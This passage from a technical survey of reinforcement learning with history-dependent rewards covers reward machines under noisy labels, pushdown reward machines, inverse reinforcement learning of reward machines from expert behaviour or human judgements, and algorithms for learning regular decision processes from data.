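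In the main experiments, the sensor for the first event in each task was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Parac and colleagues measured average returns instead of success rates. The table shows the results for the three office tasks.

| Task | Prob-IRM | Noise-unaware learner | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take coffee to the office | as good as a correct machine at all three levels | good without errors, much worse with them | never reliable |
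| Take coffee and mail to the office | as good as a correct machine at all three levels | good without errors, worse still with them | did not solve the task |
| Visit four places in order | solved at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% because of one difficult set of maps | good without errors, did not converge with them | did not solve the task |

Prob-IRM also solved three tasks with moving coloured balls at all three levels. In the hardest of these tasks, the noise-unaware learner failed even without errors because its solver timed out on a large batch of examples, so its failure there is weak evidence about the effect of noise.

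Longer tasks were harder. With 80% reliability, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. If each of five required labels is right 80% of the time, all five are right in only about a third of episodes, and false alarms reduce the share further. This leaves the solver few correctly labelled successes to learn from. The solver also slows down. On the four-place task at 80% reliability, it took 27% of the total training time on average and 75% in the worst case, compared with under 0.01% for the simple coffee task.

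When Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than an agent given the correct machine, but neither reached the best possible return. As in the drawer-and-window task, having the correct machine did not make up for poor labels.

The probabilities can also be misleading because Prob-IRM treats every sensor report as new evidence, even when the robot stands still beside a possible coffee machine and the sensor repeats the same reading. In one example, the estimated probability that the robot has coffee rises from 65% to 96% in two further steps, although the robot has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues found that this had little effect in their experiments.

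Verginis and colleagues instead turn each uncertain label into a yes or no while improving their estimate of the labelling function, which specifies which events hold where. This requires a cutoff, and learning can be sensitive to its value. In one of Parac and colleagues' tests with 80% reliability, a cutoff of 0.7 worked well, but a cutoff of 0.9 rejected every label and made learning impossible. PI-GLS (Probabilistic Induction with Genetic Local Search) also samples possible traces from uncertain labels, then uses an evolutionary search to refine the machine through small changes. This can save time when an exact solver is slow, but it does not guarantee an optimal machine.

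### Hidden dynamics

Hidden dynamics can make an ordinary reward appear to depend on history. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent in a corridor that earns a reward for entering a locked room. If the agent has visited the room with the key, going up from the corridor earns 1. Otherwise the door stays shut and the same action earns 0. A learner that sees only observations, actions and rewards will build a reward machine with two states, one for having the key and one for not having it, even though the reward depends only on whether the agent enters the room.

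The transition machine stores this part of the memory instead, with one state for having the key and another for not having it. Once the method adds that state to each recorded observation, "up from the corridor with the key" always gives a reward of 1 and "up from the corridor without the key" always gives 0, so a reward machine with a single state is enough.

This also shows where the memory is. If the transition machine has only one state, the recorded observations show no dependence on history. If the reward machine shrinks to one state once the learner knows the transition machine, the dynamics accounted for the apparent memory in the reward.

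On the random 25 × 25 grid, where the reward machine grew so much without this step, the step also saved time when data were scarce. With 1,000 traces, the whole inference took seven minutes with the step and about seven and a half hours without it. With 10,000 traces, both versions took about 70 minutes.

Two simpler measures also saved time. One removes observation-action pairs that always have the same outcome, since they cannot help tell states apart. Without this step, inference took more than seven times as long. The other removes labels the designer knows have no effect, such as "no event". When Wu and colleagues left these in, the learner given 1,000 traces exceeded 250 states and had not finished after two days.

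If the door sometimes jams, this method no longer applies, and the learner has to compare how often each outcome follows, as methods for learning regular decision processes do.

### Tasks that need unbounded counting

A machine can also keep growing when every label and reward is exact. In a task from Bester and others, the agent repeatedly visits a cell marked A. After each visit, the mark changes to B with probability one half. Once the agent has seen B, it must visit a cell marked C exactly as many times as it saw A.

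No finite reward machine can represent this task for every possible count. If the traces contain up to n visits to A, the machine needs a different state after each number of visits, because B followed by three Cs completes the task after three As but not after four. After B, it needs another state for each number of Cs still missing. That makes at least 2n states, provided the traces are varied enough to show all these differences.

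Only about one episode in a thousand has more than ten visits to A. A learner with 1,000 varied episodes will therefore see counts up to about ten and need at least 20 states. With a million episodes, it will see counts up to about 20 and need at least 40. Each machine can fit all its data and still fail on the next higher count. The machine grows only when a higher count appears, whereas noise can add states with every new trace.

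*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to a reward machine. A stack is a memory of unlimited size in which the machine can read and remove only the top symbol. Each transition depends on the machine's state, the label and the top symbol, and can replace that symbol with others. For the counting task, the machine can add a symbol for every A and remove one for every C.

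| Label | Phase after the label | Symbols on the stack |
|---|---|---|
| A | counting up | 1 |
| A | counting up | 2 |
| B | counting down | 2 |
| C | counting down | 1 |
| C | finished, with the reward | 0 |

The same few states work for any count. A counter would be enough for this task, but a stack also preserves order. In another task, the agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return by the same route. The machine stores each move on the way in, so on the way back the top symbol is the next move to reverse.

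The policy now has to handle every possible stack, which is difficult because four directions and up to ten moves give about 1.4 million stacks, including the empty one. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also train policies that see only the top k symbols. With k = 1, there are five possibilities. The top symbol is all the agent needs in the maze, but symbols further down may matter in other tasks. For a fixed maximum stack size, the paper gives a test that can confirm that the top k symbols are enough. The test compares the values and best actions of all situations that differ only below those symbols.

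In mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, the agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack learned the task every time. The agent that saw the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest maze, as did an agent that used ordinary Q-learning with counting reward automata, which have counters instead of a stack. But the counters had to store the route as one very large number, and updating that number took so long that episodes probably ended early at a time limit. In the counting task, where the numbers stay small, an agent with counters and a faster learning method did about as well as the agent that saw only the top of the stack.

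Varricchione and colleagues gave their agents the pushdown machines rather than inferring them from traces. A learner can detect the problem when its machine grows with the longest count, but a person may still have to write the pushdown machine. If episodes have a fixed maximum length, a finite machine is still possible, and a large one may be acceptable.

### From symptom to test

The causes can occur together, so a positive test for one does not rule out the others. The labels and the next observations are worth checking before adding states, because errors in either can look like memory in the reward.

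| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The same move earns different rewards after different labels | The reward has a memory | Infer the smallest machine and try it on new label sequences |
| The same observation and action lead to different next observations | The dynamics have a memory, or chance plays a part | Repeat the action after the same history; if the outcome is now constant, infer a transition machine first |
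| Identical labels lead to rewards that vary around a fixed amount | The reward is random | Repeat the sequence to estimate the spread, then allow for it in the learner |
| Identical labels lead to a reward on some occasions and none on others | The reward is random, a label is wrong, or a label is missing | Compare the labels with images or a second sensor, and see whether one changed label also explains later rewards |
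| The machine grows with almost every new trace | The learner is fitting noise | Allow a tolerance for rewards or a cost for ignoring traces, and see whether the machine stops growing |
| The machine grows only when a longer count or route appears | The task needs unbounded memory | Test a count just beyond the longest one in the data; if the machine fails, try a counter or a stack |
| Two machines fit equally well however many traces arrive | The behaviour policy avoids the deciding situation | Find a sequence on which they disagree and, if it is safe, try it |

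## Learning when no reward is observed

All the methods so far need a source that supplies rewards. Sometimes the learner only has access to a person who does the task well, or who can judge whether a robot did it well, and must infer what that person wants. For example, the coffee robot could watch an experienced courier and try to work out what the courier is aiming for. Inferring a reward from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.

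Most methods for inferring an unobserved reward assume that it doesn't depend on history. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which such methods gave poor results, often no reward at all, when the true reward depended on history.

### Finding the machine in an expert's policy

In cell (1, 1), the courier heads for the coffee machine before it has coffee, heads for the office while carrying coffee, and moves at random after the delivery, when it can earn no more reward. Representing these three behaviours in the same cell requires at least three machine states.

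Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, build an algorithm on this observation. The learner knows the environment's transition probabilities and event labels. It also knows how the expert acts, in the form of the probability π(a | s, σ) of each action a in each state s after each possible label sequence σ, up to some length. The expert's choice depends on σ only through the machine state u(σ), so

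π(a | s, σ) ≠ π(a | s, σ′) implies u(σ) ≠ u(σ′).

Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of sequences a negative example. The learner then proceeds in three steps.

1. It collects the negative examples among all sequences up to the chosen length.
2. A SAT solver looks for the smallest machine that sends the two sequences of each pair to different states. As in JIRP, it tries one state, then two, and so on.
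3. With the transitions fixed, an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method finds rewards that make the expert's policy optimal in the product.

In the coffee task, the empty sequence, *coffee*, and *coffee, office* are three negative examples that together rule out every two-state machine. A learner with recorded rewards needed a second delivery to rule these machines out. The courier's behaviour rules them out right after the first delivery, because a courier who expected another reward would head back to the coffee machine.

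The method assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

E Σ γᵗ · ( rₜ + λ · H(π) ),

where H(π) is the entropy of the expert's action probabilities in the current situation and λ sets the size of the bonus. Such an expert prefers better actions but never rules any out, so enough demonstrations will eventually cover every history that the environment allows. A courier who always took the shortest route would never show what to do after visiting the coffee machine twice.

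Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| · n² are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and n is the maximum number of machine states. They consider the true machine and the learned one running side by side in the environment, which gives at most |S| · n² combinations of states. Any longer history must repeat a combination, and removing the steps between the repeats does not change where the history ends. So if the two machines conflict on long histories, they also conflict on short ones. For the coffee task, the bound is 25 × 3² = 225 steps.

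Histories much shorter than the bound often suffice. In one experiment, an expert patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a 4 × 4 grid. The bound was 256 steps, but six were enough. The solver found six machines, which were all the same as the true machine except for how their states were numbered. In a 3 × 3 version with a hallway between the rooms, the researchers used histories of nine steps because the expert needed more steps to reach the machine's later states.

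These results assume that the learner knows the expert's action probabilities exactly. Frequencies estimated from finitely many demonstrations nearly always differ a little, even when the machine state is the same. Treating every small difference as a negative example would force the solver to add states the task does not need. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), extends the theory to demonstrations and adds examples with a robotic arm and data from experiments with mice.

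### Learning the labels too

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab and colleagues no longer give the learner any labels. A history is now a sequence of grid cells, and the SAT solver has extra variables that assign a label to each cell. It searches for the labels and the transitions together, and the same bound on the length of histories applies.

The 2026 paper describes its method as the first to learn both a reward machine and its events from scratch. However, *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) had already described learning the two together from visual demonstrations of robot tasks. The 2026 paper's more distinctive contribution is its proof of how much behaviour is sufficient.

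The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. For the patrol task, histories of up to nine steps gave 414 million negative examples, most of them redundant. An active version of the method therefore starts with short histories and extends only the most useful ones.

1. It takes a sample of the candidate machines that fit the behaviour so far, for example 200 of them.
2. It searches for pairs of histories, one step longer than before, that end in the same cell. For each pair, it counts how many candidates send both histories to the same machine state and how many send them to different states. The smaller count is the pair's score, so an even split scores 100 and a split of 190 to 10 scores 10.
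3. It looks up how the expert acts after the 250 highest-scoring pairs. If the expert's action probabilities differ within a pair, the learner eliminates every candidate that sends both histories to the same state.
4. It solves the problem again with these new constraints, and repeats the process with longer histories until only renamed copies of one machine remain.

If the expert acts the same way after both histories, the learner can't eliminate any candidates, because an expert may act the same way in two different machine states. An even split therefore removes half of the candidates only when the expert's actions differ.

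| Patrol task | All histories | Selected histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Number of histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Both versions recovered the true machine and the true grouping of cells. In a separate set of 30 trials, the active version did so within 13 steps in 96.6% of trials with samples of 200 candidates, and in 83.3% with samples of 100. When the learner chose pairs at random, an average of 378 candidates remained.

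The second task was to alternate between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. Histories of three steps left more than 150,000 candidates, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. With samples of 100, the active version found the true machine in all 15 trials by 12 steps. Random pairs had produced no useful constraints by 20 steps.

The learner has to choose a history and find out what the expert would do after it. This is easy if the expert is a program, but a human courier would have to walk the route or imagine having walked it. The method also needs a finite set of states and exact action probabilities, so Shehab and colleagues describe their work as a foundation rather than a finished practical method.

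### Two machines behind the same behaviour

Even the expert's complete policy does not determine the reward. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent if an expert optimal for one acts the same as an expert optimal for the other after every history that can occur. Their method is guaranteed to find a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

The coffee task shows how different two such machines can be. Both machines below have the usual three states and transitions, and γ is 0.9.

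| Event | Reward in machine A | Reward in machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the first coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| Any further move before the delivery | 0 | −0.1 |
| First delivery | 1 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

For a courier with coffee three steps from the office, the best return is 0.81 under machine A and −0.1 − 0.09 = −0.19 under machine B, a difference of 1. Every other plan also returns 1 less under machine B. For example, never delivering the coffee returns 0 under machine A and −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 − … = −1 under machine B. The best plan is therefore the same under both machines. Before the courier has coffee, the two machines give equal returns, because the reward of 0.9 for fetching it cancels the later loss of 1, discounted by one step. This construction is an instance of potential-based reward shaping.

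The courier therefore behaves identically under both machines in any building, so no number of demonstrations is enough to distinguish them. But machine A describes somebody who wants coffee delivered, while machine B describes somebody who likes fetching coffee and dislikes carrying it. The difference matters if an agent later uses either machine with another discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the office is 12 steps from the coffee machine. An agent with machine A delivers the coffee, but one with machine B never fetches it, because the penalty for carrying it would be about 1.04 and the reward for fetching it is only 0.9.

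Equivalent machines can also have different states. In one task from Shehab and colleagues (2025), a robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement. It earns 1 at every step after it succeeds, but if it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so the expert acts at random. The true machine has four states, but the solver found more than 1,000 four-state machines that fit the behaviour. It also found a three-state machine, which has to treat success and failure as the same state.

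An agent can still use the three-state machine to learn to avoid the forbidden arrangement, because transitions into the shared state can have different rewards. But nobody could tell from the machine's final state whether the robot had succeeded.

### Choosing the most probable machine

Topper and colleagues deal with ambiguity by giving every machine a probability. They assume that the expert chooses action a in environment state s and machine state u with probability

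P(a | s, u) = exp(α · Q(s, u, a)) / Σ exp(α · Q(s, u, a′)),

where Q is the best expected return after the action and the sum runs over all actions a′. The larger α is, the fewer mistakes the expert makes. Multiplying these probabilities over a demonstration shows how well a machine explains it.

Suppose the courier has just made the first delivery and steps away from the coffee machine. If only the first delivery earns a reward, all four moves are equally good, and the step has probability 0.25. If every delivery of a fresh coffee earned a reward, the step would delay all later rewards by two moves. With γ = 0.9 and α = 50, its probability would be about 0.0018. The step favours the first explanation by a factor of about 140. A step towards the coffee machine would favour the second explanation, but only by a factor of two.

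When the behaviour fits more than one machine, the choice between them depends on the prior. Topper and colleagues give each transition a 3/4 probability of having reward 0 and a 3/5 probability of leaving the machine state unchanged. If the possible rewards are −0.1, 0, 0.9 and 1, this prior makes machine A 81 times as probable as machine B, because A has one transition with a nonzero reward and B has three. This preference for the simpler machine is sensible, but it comes from the prior rather than from evidence about the courier.

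There are too many machines to check them all, so the method uses simulated annealing, which repeatedly changes a few transitions or rewards at random. It always accepts a change that makes the machine more probable. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a change that makes the machine less probable, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

In three grid worlds, agents trained on the inferred machines did as well as the expert or better. In a coffee world, the agent's average reward was 0.68, compared with 0.55 for the expert. In another, where strong coffee earned 2 and weak coffee 1, the agent averaged 2.0 and the expert 1.37. The agents could do better than the expert because the researchers had made the expert imperfect. However, the researchers also gave the learner the labels, the correct number of machine states and the possible reward values. The comparison measured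 only behaviour, so it could not have distinguished machine A from machine B.

The learner can have even less to infer if a person already knows the order of the subtasks. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022), a person writes the reward machine with symbols in place of the reward values, and the method infers the values from a few demonstrations.

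### When the actions are hidden

A video of the courier shows positions but not the commands a robot would need to follow the same route. *Learning non-Markovian Decision-Making from State-only Sequences* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) treats the actions as hidden variables. The learner fits a policy that can depend on the whole sequence of states, and it learns how actions change the state through its own practice.

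They do not infer an automaton. The reward comes from the learned policy, as the logarithm of the probability that the policy would produce the next state:

r = log Σ π(a | history) · p(s′ | s, a),

with the sum over actions, or an integral if the actions are continuous. If the policy would produce the observed next state with probability 0.8, the reward is about −0.22. If the probability is 0.01, the reward is about −4.6. The reward therefore measures how closely a move resembles the demonstrations.

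In one experiment by Qin and colleagues, an agent had to draw a cubic curve while moving sideways at constant speed. It needs its last four positions to determine the next point, because the next height is 4y₀ − 6y₁ + 4y₂ − y₃, where y₀ is the current height and y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the previous three, most recent first. They also report results on simulated robots that are competitive with those of methods that were given the actions.

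The curve-drawing model over-imitated when it was reused to reach a given goal, copying parts of a demonstration that the goal does not require. A reward for resembling the demonstrator does not separate the purpose of a movement from its style. Unlike a reward machine, it also has no readable states that someone could inspect to tell the two apart.

### From a judgement to rewards for each step

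A person who cannot demonstrate a task may still be able to score attempts at it. The learner then has to divide the score of a whole episode among its steps. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a memory h to each step:

hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ), score = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁).

The learner has to find both the rule δ that updates the memory and the reward function R. This can be framed as multiple instance learning, in which a learner sees labels only for groups of items. Each episode is a group and its steps are the items.

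Suppose a judge scores four coffee episodes. A model without memory has to give *coffee* and *office* fixed rewards, and setting each to 0.2 minimises the squared error.

| Episode | Judge's score | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| office | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| coffee | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| office, coffee | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| coffee, office | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

A model without memory always gives the last two episodes the same score, because a sum does not depend on order. Adding memory lets the model set h to 1 after *coffee* and give a reward of 1 for *office* only when h is 1, which matches all four scores.

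The choice of episodes matters too. If the judge only scored episodes in which every coffee reached the office, a reward of 1 for fetching coffee would also fit the scores. The episode *coffee*, with a score of 0, rules out that reward.

Early and colleagues use an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with a memory of two numbers. In one of their tasks, an agent must collect a key before entering a treasure zone. The mean squared error of the predicted scores was 7.76 without memory and 0.39 with their best design. Another design predicted the score from the memory and used the change in this prediction at each step as the reward. Its score error was slightly lower, at 0.36, but its error on individual rewards was about ten times that of the best design, so a model that predicts scores well can still give an agent misleading rewards.

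Agents trained with the best design's rewards and memory performed nearly as well as agents that had the true ones, and did better in two of the five tasks. One of these was to land a spacecraft, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. Agents trained with the other two LSTM designs almost never learned to hover.

However, a program produced all the scores. Early and colleagues tested the effect of unreliable judges by randomly swapping scores between episodes. On nearly every measure, their best design stayed more accurate than the model without memory given correct scores until at least 30% of the scores were swapped. Random swaps are a mild test, because people's errors may follow a pattern.

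People also find it easier to compare two episodes than to give exact scores. A common way to learn from comparisons assumes that a judge prefers episode A to episode B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A))),

where G is the sum of an episode's step rewards. If judges prefer *coffee, office* to *office, coffee* 90% of the time, a model without memory still predicts 50%. A model with memory can fit the judgements by making the sums differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. Comparisons determine only such differences, so adding the same amount to every episode's sum changes nothing. Early and colleagues leave learning from comparisons to future work.

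*Learning Reward Machines through Preference Queries over Sequences* (Hsiung and colleagues, 2023) infers an explicit reward machine from comparisons. Its algorithm, REMAP, adapts L\* by asking which of two sequences is better instead of what their rewards are. The observation table contains variables in place of numbers, and a constraint solver finds values consistent with the answers. Hsiung and colleagues prove that the algorithm is correct and terminates.

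### Assumptions about people

Each method connects behaviour or judgements to rewards through an assumption about the person.

| Method | Evidence | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Shehab and colleagues, known labels | Action probabilities after each label sequence | Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness |
| Shehab and colleagues, unknown labels | Action probabilities after each state sequence | The same |
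| Topper and colleagues | States, labels and actions | Makes costly mistakes exponentially less often, at a rate the learner has to set |
| Qin and colleagues | States only | Chooses well enough to be worth imitating |
| Early and colleagues | Scores of whole episodes | Adds up step rewards that may depend on a memory |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Comparisons of sequences | Answers consistently |

If the assumption is wrong, the learner attributes the person's habits to the reward. When a courier avoids the stairs because of a sore knee, the learner infers a penalty for using them. A real courier also goes home after the last delivery instead of wandering at random, so the learner may infer a reward for being at the exit.

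Human judgements have a similar problem. Early and colleagues cite psychological findings that people remember an experience mainly by its best or worst moment and its end. If customers rate holidays this way, a model with memory can learn the pattern and predict the ratings well, but an agent trained on it will plan a spectacular last day at the expense of the rest. A model without memory could not represent this bias, but it would predict the ratings less accurately. Early and colleagues argue for including the bias in the model, but leave open whether the agent should maximise the ratings people give or the enjoyment they had.

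## Learning a regular decision process by grouping histories

An agent can learn a regular decision process (RDP) from its own records of actions, observations and rewards, without assumptions about a person. The learner groups histories into automaton states. Two histories belong to the same state if the same futures are equally likely after both, whatever the agent does next. L\* similarly grouped prefixes by their rewards, but in a random environment the learner has to compare how often each future follows each history.

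Suppose the office door opens with probability 0.9 if the robot has rung the bell and 0.2 if it has not, and the door looks the same in both cases. Histories with and without a ring then belong to different states, while histories with one ring and with two belong to the same state. If the robot pushes the door ten times after one ring and ten times after two, the number of successes will differ about 69% of the time, even though the probability of opening is the same. The learner therefore has to decide how large a difference to attribute to chance, and it can err by merging histories that belong to different states or by separating histories that belong to the same one.

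- It can join distinct states. If it treats histories with and without a ring as one state, it estimates a single probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9. Ringing then seems useless, so the robot saves itself the trouble and pushes the door five times on average before it opens.
- It can split one state in two. If it separates one ring from two, the best policy stays the same, but each state gets only part of the data. If the states that follow are split as well, their number can grow with every step.

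A test that reacts to small differences splits too often, and a test that ignores them joins too often.

### Clustering histories by the next observation

Abadi and Brafman (2020), in *Learning and Solving Regular Decision Processes*, presented the first algorithm for learning RDPs from data. One application they had in mind was personal health tracking, where the effect of a meal or a walk may depend on a long series of earlier activities. Their algorithm, S3M ("Sample, Merge, Mealy Machine"), repeats five steps.

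1. The agent collects episodes. In one version it acts at random, favouring actions it has tried less often after the current observation. In the other, which they call smart sampling, it mostly follows the best policy it has learned so far.
2. For every recorded history and next action, the algorithm counts how often each observation came next.
3. It clusters histories with similar frequencies and gives each cluster a label.
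4. FlexFringe, a software library for learning automata, merges states to find a Mealy machine that outputs the right label after each history.
5. The pair of current observation and machine state becomes the agent's new state, and the agent collects more episodes.

The clustering step measures the difference between two distributions P and Q by their Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P, Q) = Σ P(o) · log( P(o) / Q(o) ),

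with the sum over the possible observations o. For a door that opens 90% of the time after one history and 80% after another, the divergence is about 0.04. For 90% and 20%, it is about 1.15. The algorithm joins two clusters if both have enough samples and their divergence is below a threshold, starting with the closest pairs. It then adds each rarer history to the cluster it resembles most.

S3M tries several thresholds and keeps the clustering with the lowest loss. The loss falls as the clusters predict the recorded observations better, but it includes a penalty that grows with the number of clusters and the number of outcomes each one allows. Without this penalty, the finest clustering would always have the lowest loss, because smaller clusters can fit chance variations in the data more closely.

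Histories in the same cluster may need different automaton states. In the T-maze, each corridor cell looks the same whichever sign the agent saw, so histories with different signs get the same label until the agent reaches the junction and turns. To output the correct label at that turn, the Mealy machine needs separate states for the two signs all the way along the corridor.

To choose its actions, the agent uses UCT, a tree search that simulates many possible continuations from the current observation and machine state. The machine supplies the probabilities for the next observation and then moves to its own next state, so the agent never has to build the whole product. During the search, UCT picks the action a with the highest value of

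Q(a) + c · √( log n / nₐ ),

where n is the number of visits to the current situation, nₐ is the number of times the search has tried a there, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.

Abadi and Brafman tested S3M on three two-armed bandit problems and a 4 × 4 maze. In the maze, the goal was five steps away and 10% of moves went in the opposite direction. The last column of the table gives the average distance between the true and learned probabilities after 150,000 steps. With two possible outcomes, a distance of 0.10 means each probability is off by about 0.07.

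| Task | How the history matters | Model error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating bandit | The arms win with probability 0.9 and 0.2, and the two values swap after every win | 0.10 |
| Malfunctioning bandit | After a fixed number of pulls, one arm cannot win for one turn | 0.11 |
| Cheating bandit | Both arms win 20% of the time until the agent performs a secret sequence of pulls, after which every pull wins | 0.11 |
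| Maze | The agent's orientation turns by 90° after every three actions | 0.19 |

The rotating bandit needs only two automaton states, one for an even number of wins so far and one for an odd number. An agent that tracks them can win 90% of the time, while an agent that always pulls the same arm wins about a third of the time in the long run, because it makes most of its pulls when that arm has only a 20% chance of winning.

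With smart sampling, S3M generally found optimal or nearly optimal policies. Random sampling also did reasonably well, except in the cheating bandit, probably because too few random episodes contained the secret sequence. The two versions did about equally well in the maze. R-max, which treated the current observation as the full state, did much worse in the bandits and somewhat worse in the maze. This comparison mainly confirms that the tasks require memory, since R-max had none and each result is an average over only five runs.

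The learned machines had many more states than necessary because S3M often split states. The agents still acted well, but the tasks were tiny. Extra states do more harm in a larger environment, where each one has to be learned from fewer episodes.

*Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (Lenaers and van Otterlo, 2021) introduces a toolchain for experiments of this kind, with incremental learning and a comparison of several solution methods.

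### Pooling histories instead of waiting for each one

S3M depends on statistics for individual histories, but long histories rarely repeat. Ronca and De Giacomo illustrate the problem with a grid of two rows and m columns. The agent moves one column to the right at each step and chooses the row. Each column has an enemy, and the agent earns 1 whenever it avoids the enemy. The enemy in column i has two possible probabilities of being in the first row. Each time the agent runs into an enemy, all enemies switch to their other probability.

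Suppose there are 30 columns and the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Even if the agent always made the same choices, two episodes would have the same outcome in a given column only 52% of the time. The probability that they match in all 30 columns is about 3 in a billion. With 1,000 episodes there are about 500,000 pairs, so the probability that any complete history occurs twice is at most about 0.15%.

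For nearly every long history, S3M therefore has only one example of what happened next, so the recorded frequency of meeting an enemy is either 0% or 100%. Adding such a history to the most similar cluster helps little, because one outcome is almost no evidence of which cluster is right.

The agent only has to remember its column and which set of probabilities applies, and this takes 60 automaton states. Ronca and De Giacomo use methods that build these states gradually and pool data from all histories that lead to the same state.

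In the first column, there are four possible histories, because the agent can choose either row and may or may not meet the enemy there. These histories lead to two states, one for each set of probabilities. Once the learner has grouped the histories by state, each state has four possible continuations, which gives eight cases to sort in the second column. These again lead to two states, so every later column also has eight cases, while the number of complete histories grows to 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸. The learner therefore no longer has to wait for any particular history to repeat. If the agent chooses rows at random, each of the eight cases in a later column occurs in 100 to 150 of the 1,000 episodes on average.

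The drawback is that if the learner wrongly joins two states in, say, the second column, it mixes their data in every later column.

The automaton in this method is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA). In each state it generates a symbol with certain probabilities, and the symbol determines the next state. Each symbol consists of an action, an observation and a reward. In an RDP the agent chooses the actions, and once it chooses them by a fixed random rule, the RDP becomes a PDFA. The learning algorithm uses this fact in five steps.

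1. It assumes that the automaton has at most ℓ states, starting with ℓ = 1.
2. At each step, the agent ends the episode with probability p = 1/(10ℓ + 1). Otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random.
3. From these episodes, an existing algorithm called AdaCT learns a PDFA.
4. The method removes the effect of the agent's random choices from the PDFA's probabilities, which gives an MDP whose states are the automaton states.
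5. It solves this MDP by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values are accurate enough. It then outputs the policy, increases ℓ by one and starts again with new episodes.

For ℓ = 10, the stop probability is 1/101, so the average episode has 100 actions and about 90% of episodes have at least ten. This gives the agent a fair chance of reaching every state. A fixed stop probability, if too high, would end most episodes before they reached the later states.

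Step 4 is a simple division. Suppose the robot has four possible actions and has rung the bell. The PDFA generates "push, door opens" with probability (100/101) × (1/4) × 0.9, or about 0.223. Dividing by the probability of continuing and choosing to push, (100/101) × (1/4), gives 0.9, the probability that the door opens when pushed. If several observations lead to the same next state with the same reward, the method adds their probabilities.

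The stop probability depends on ℓ, so the method discards the earlier episodes whenever ℓ changes. With a known upper limit on the number of states, the agent can keep one stop probability and reuse all its recorded episodes.

Ronca and De Giacomo prove that the method finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in the quantities describing the RDP. They report no experiments, and Deb and colleagues observe that the method came without a practical implementation. It would be slow in a task like the cheating bandit, because the agent explores at random throughout and never uses an already learned policy to reach interesting states.

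Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022) continued this work in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov abstraction maps histories to states in a way that makes the process Markov, as the automaton of an RDP does. Their method also has a guarantee, but according to Deb and colleagues, it is effective only in small environments.

### Candidate states, suffix sets and the merge test

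Often an agent cannot explore and must learn from a fixed set of previously recorded episodes. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) introduced RegORL for this setting. RegORL divides the episodes into two halves and learns the automaton from the first. It then uses the automaton to add the corresponding state to every step of the second half, which turns the history-dependent records into ordinary MDP data. Any existing offline algorithm for MDPs can then compute the policy from this data.

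The automaton learner, ADACT-H, assumes that all episodes have the same length H. It builds the states for step 1, then those for step 2, and so on. At each step it does the following.

1. It forms a candidate state for every combination of a state from the previous step, an action and an observation. The candidate's suffix set contains the rest of every episode that passed through that combination.
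2. It accepts the candidate with the largest suffix set as a state.
3. It takes the other candidates one at a time and compares their suffix sets with those of the states it has already accepted for this step.
4. If a candidate differs from all of them, it becomes a new state. Otherwise, the algorithm merges it with a state it resembles and combines their suffix sets, so that later comparisons have more data.

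The comparison uses the prefix distance, which is the largest difference in probability for any particular beginning of the future:

d(Z₁, Z₂) = max over all beginnings e of | P₁(e) − P₂(e) |,

where P₁(e) and P₂(e) are the fractions of episodes in suffix sets Z₁ and Z₂ that continue with e. A beginning can be one step long or extend to the end of the episode. The algorithm treats the two as distinct if

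d(Z₁, Z₂) ≥ √( 2 · log( 8 · (A·R·O)^ℓ / δ ) / m ).

Here A, R and O are the numbers of actions, rewards and observations, ℓ is now the number of steps left in the episode, m is the size of the smaller suffix set, and δ is the accepted probability of error for one test. The threshold falls as m grows. It rises with the number of possible futures, because comparing more futures makes it more likely that one of them differs by chance.

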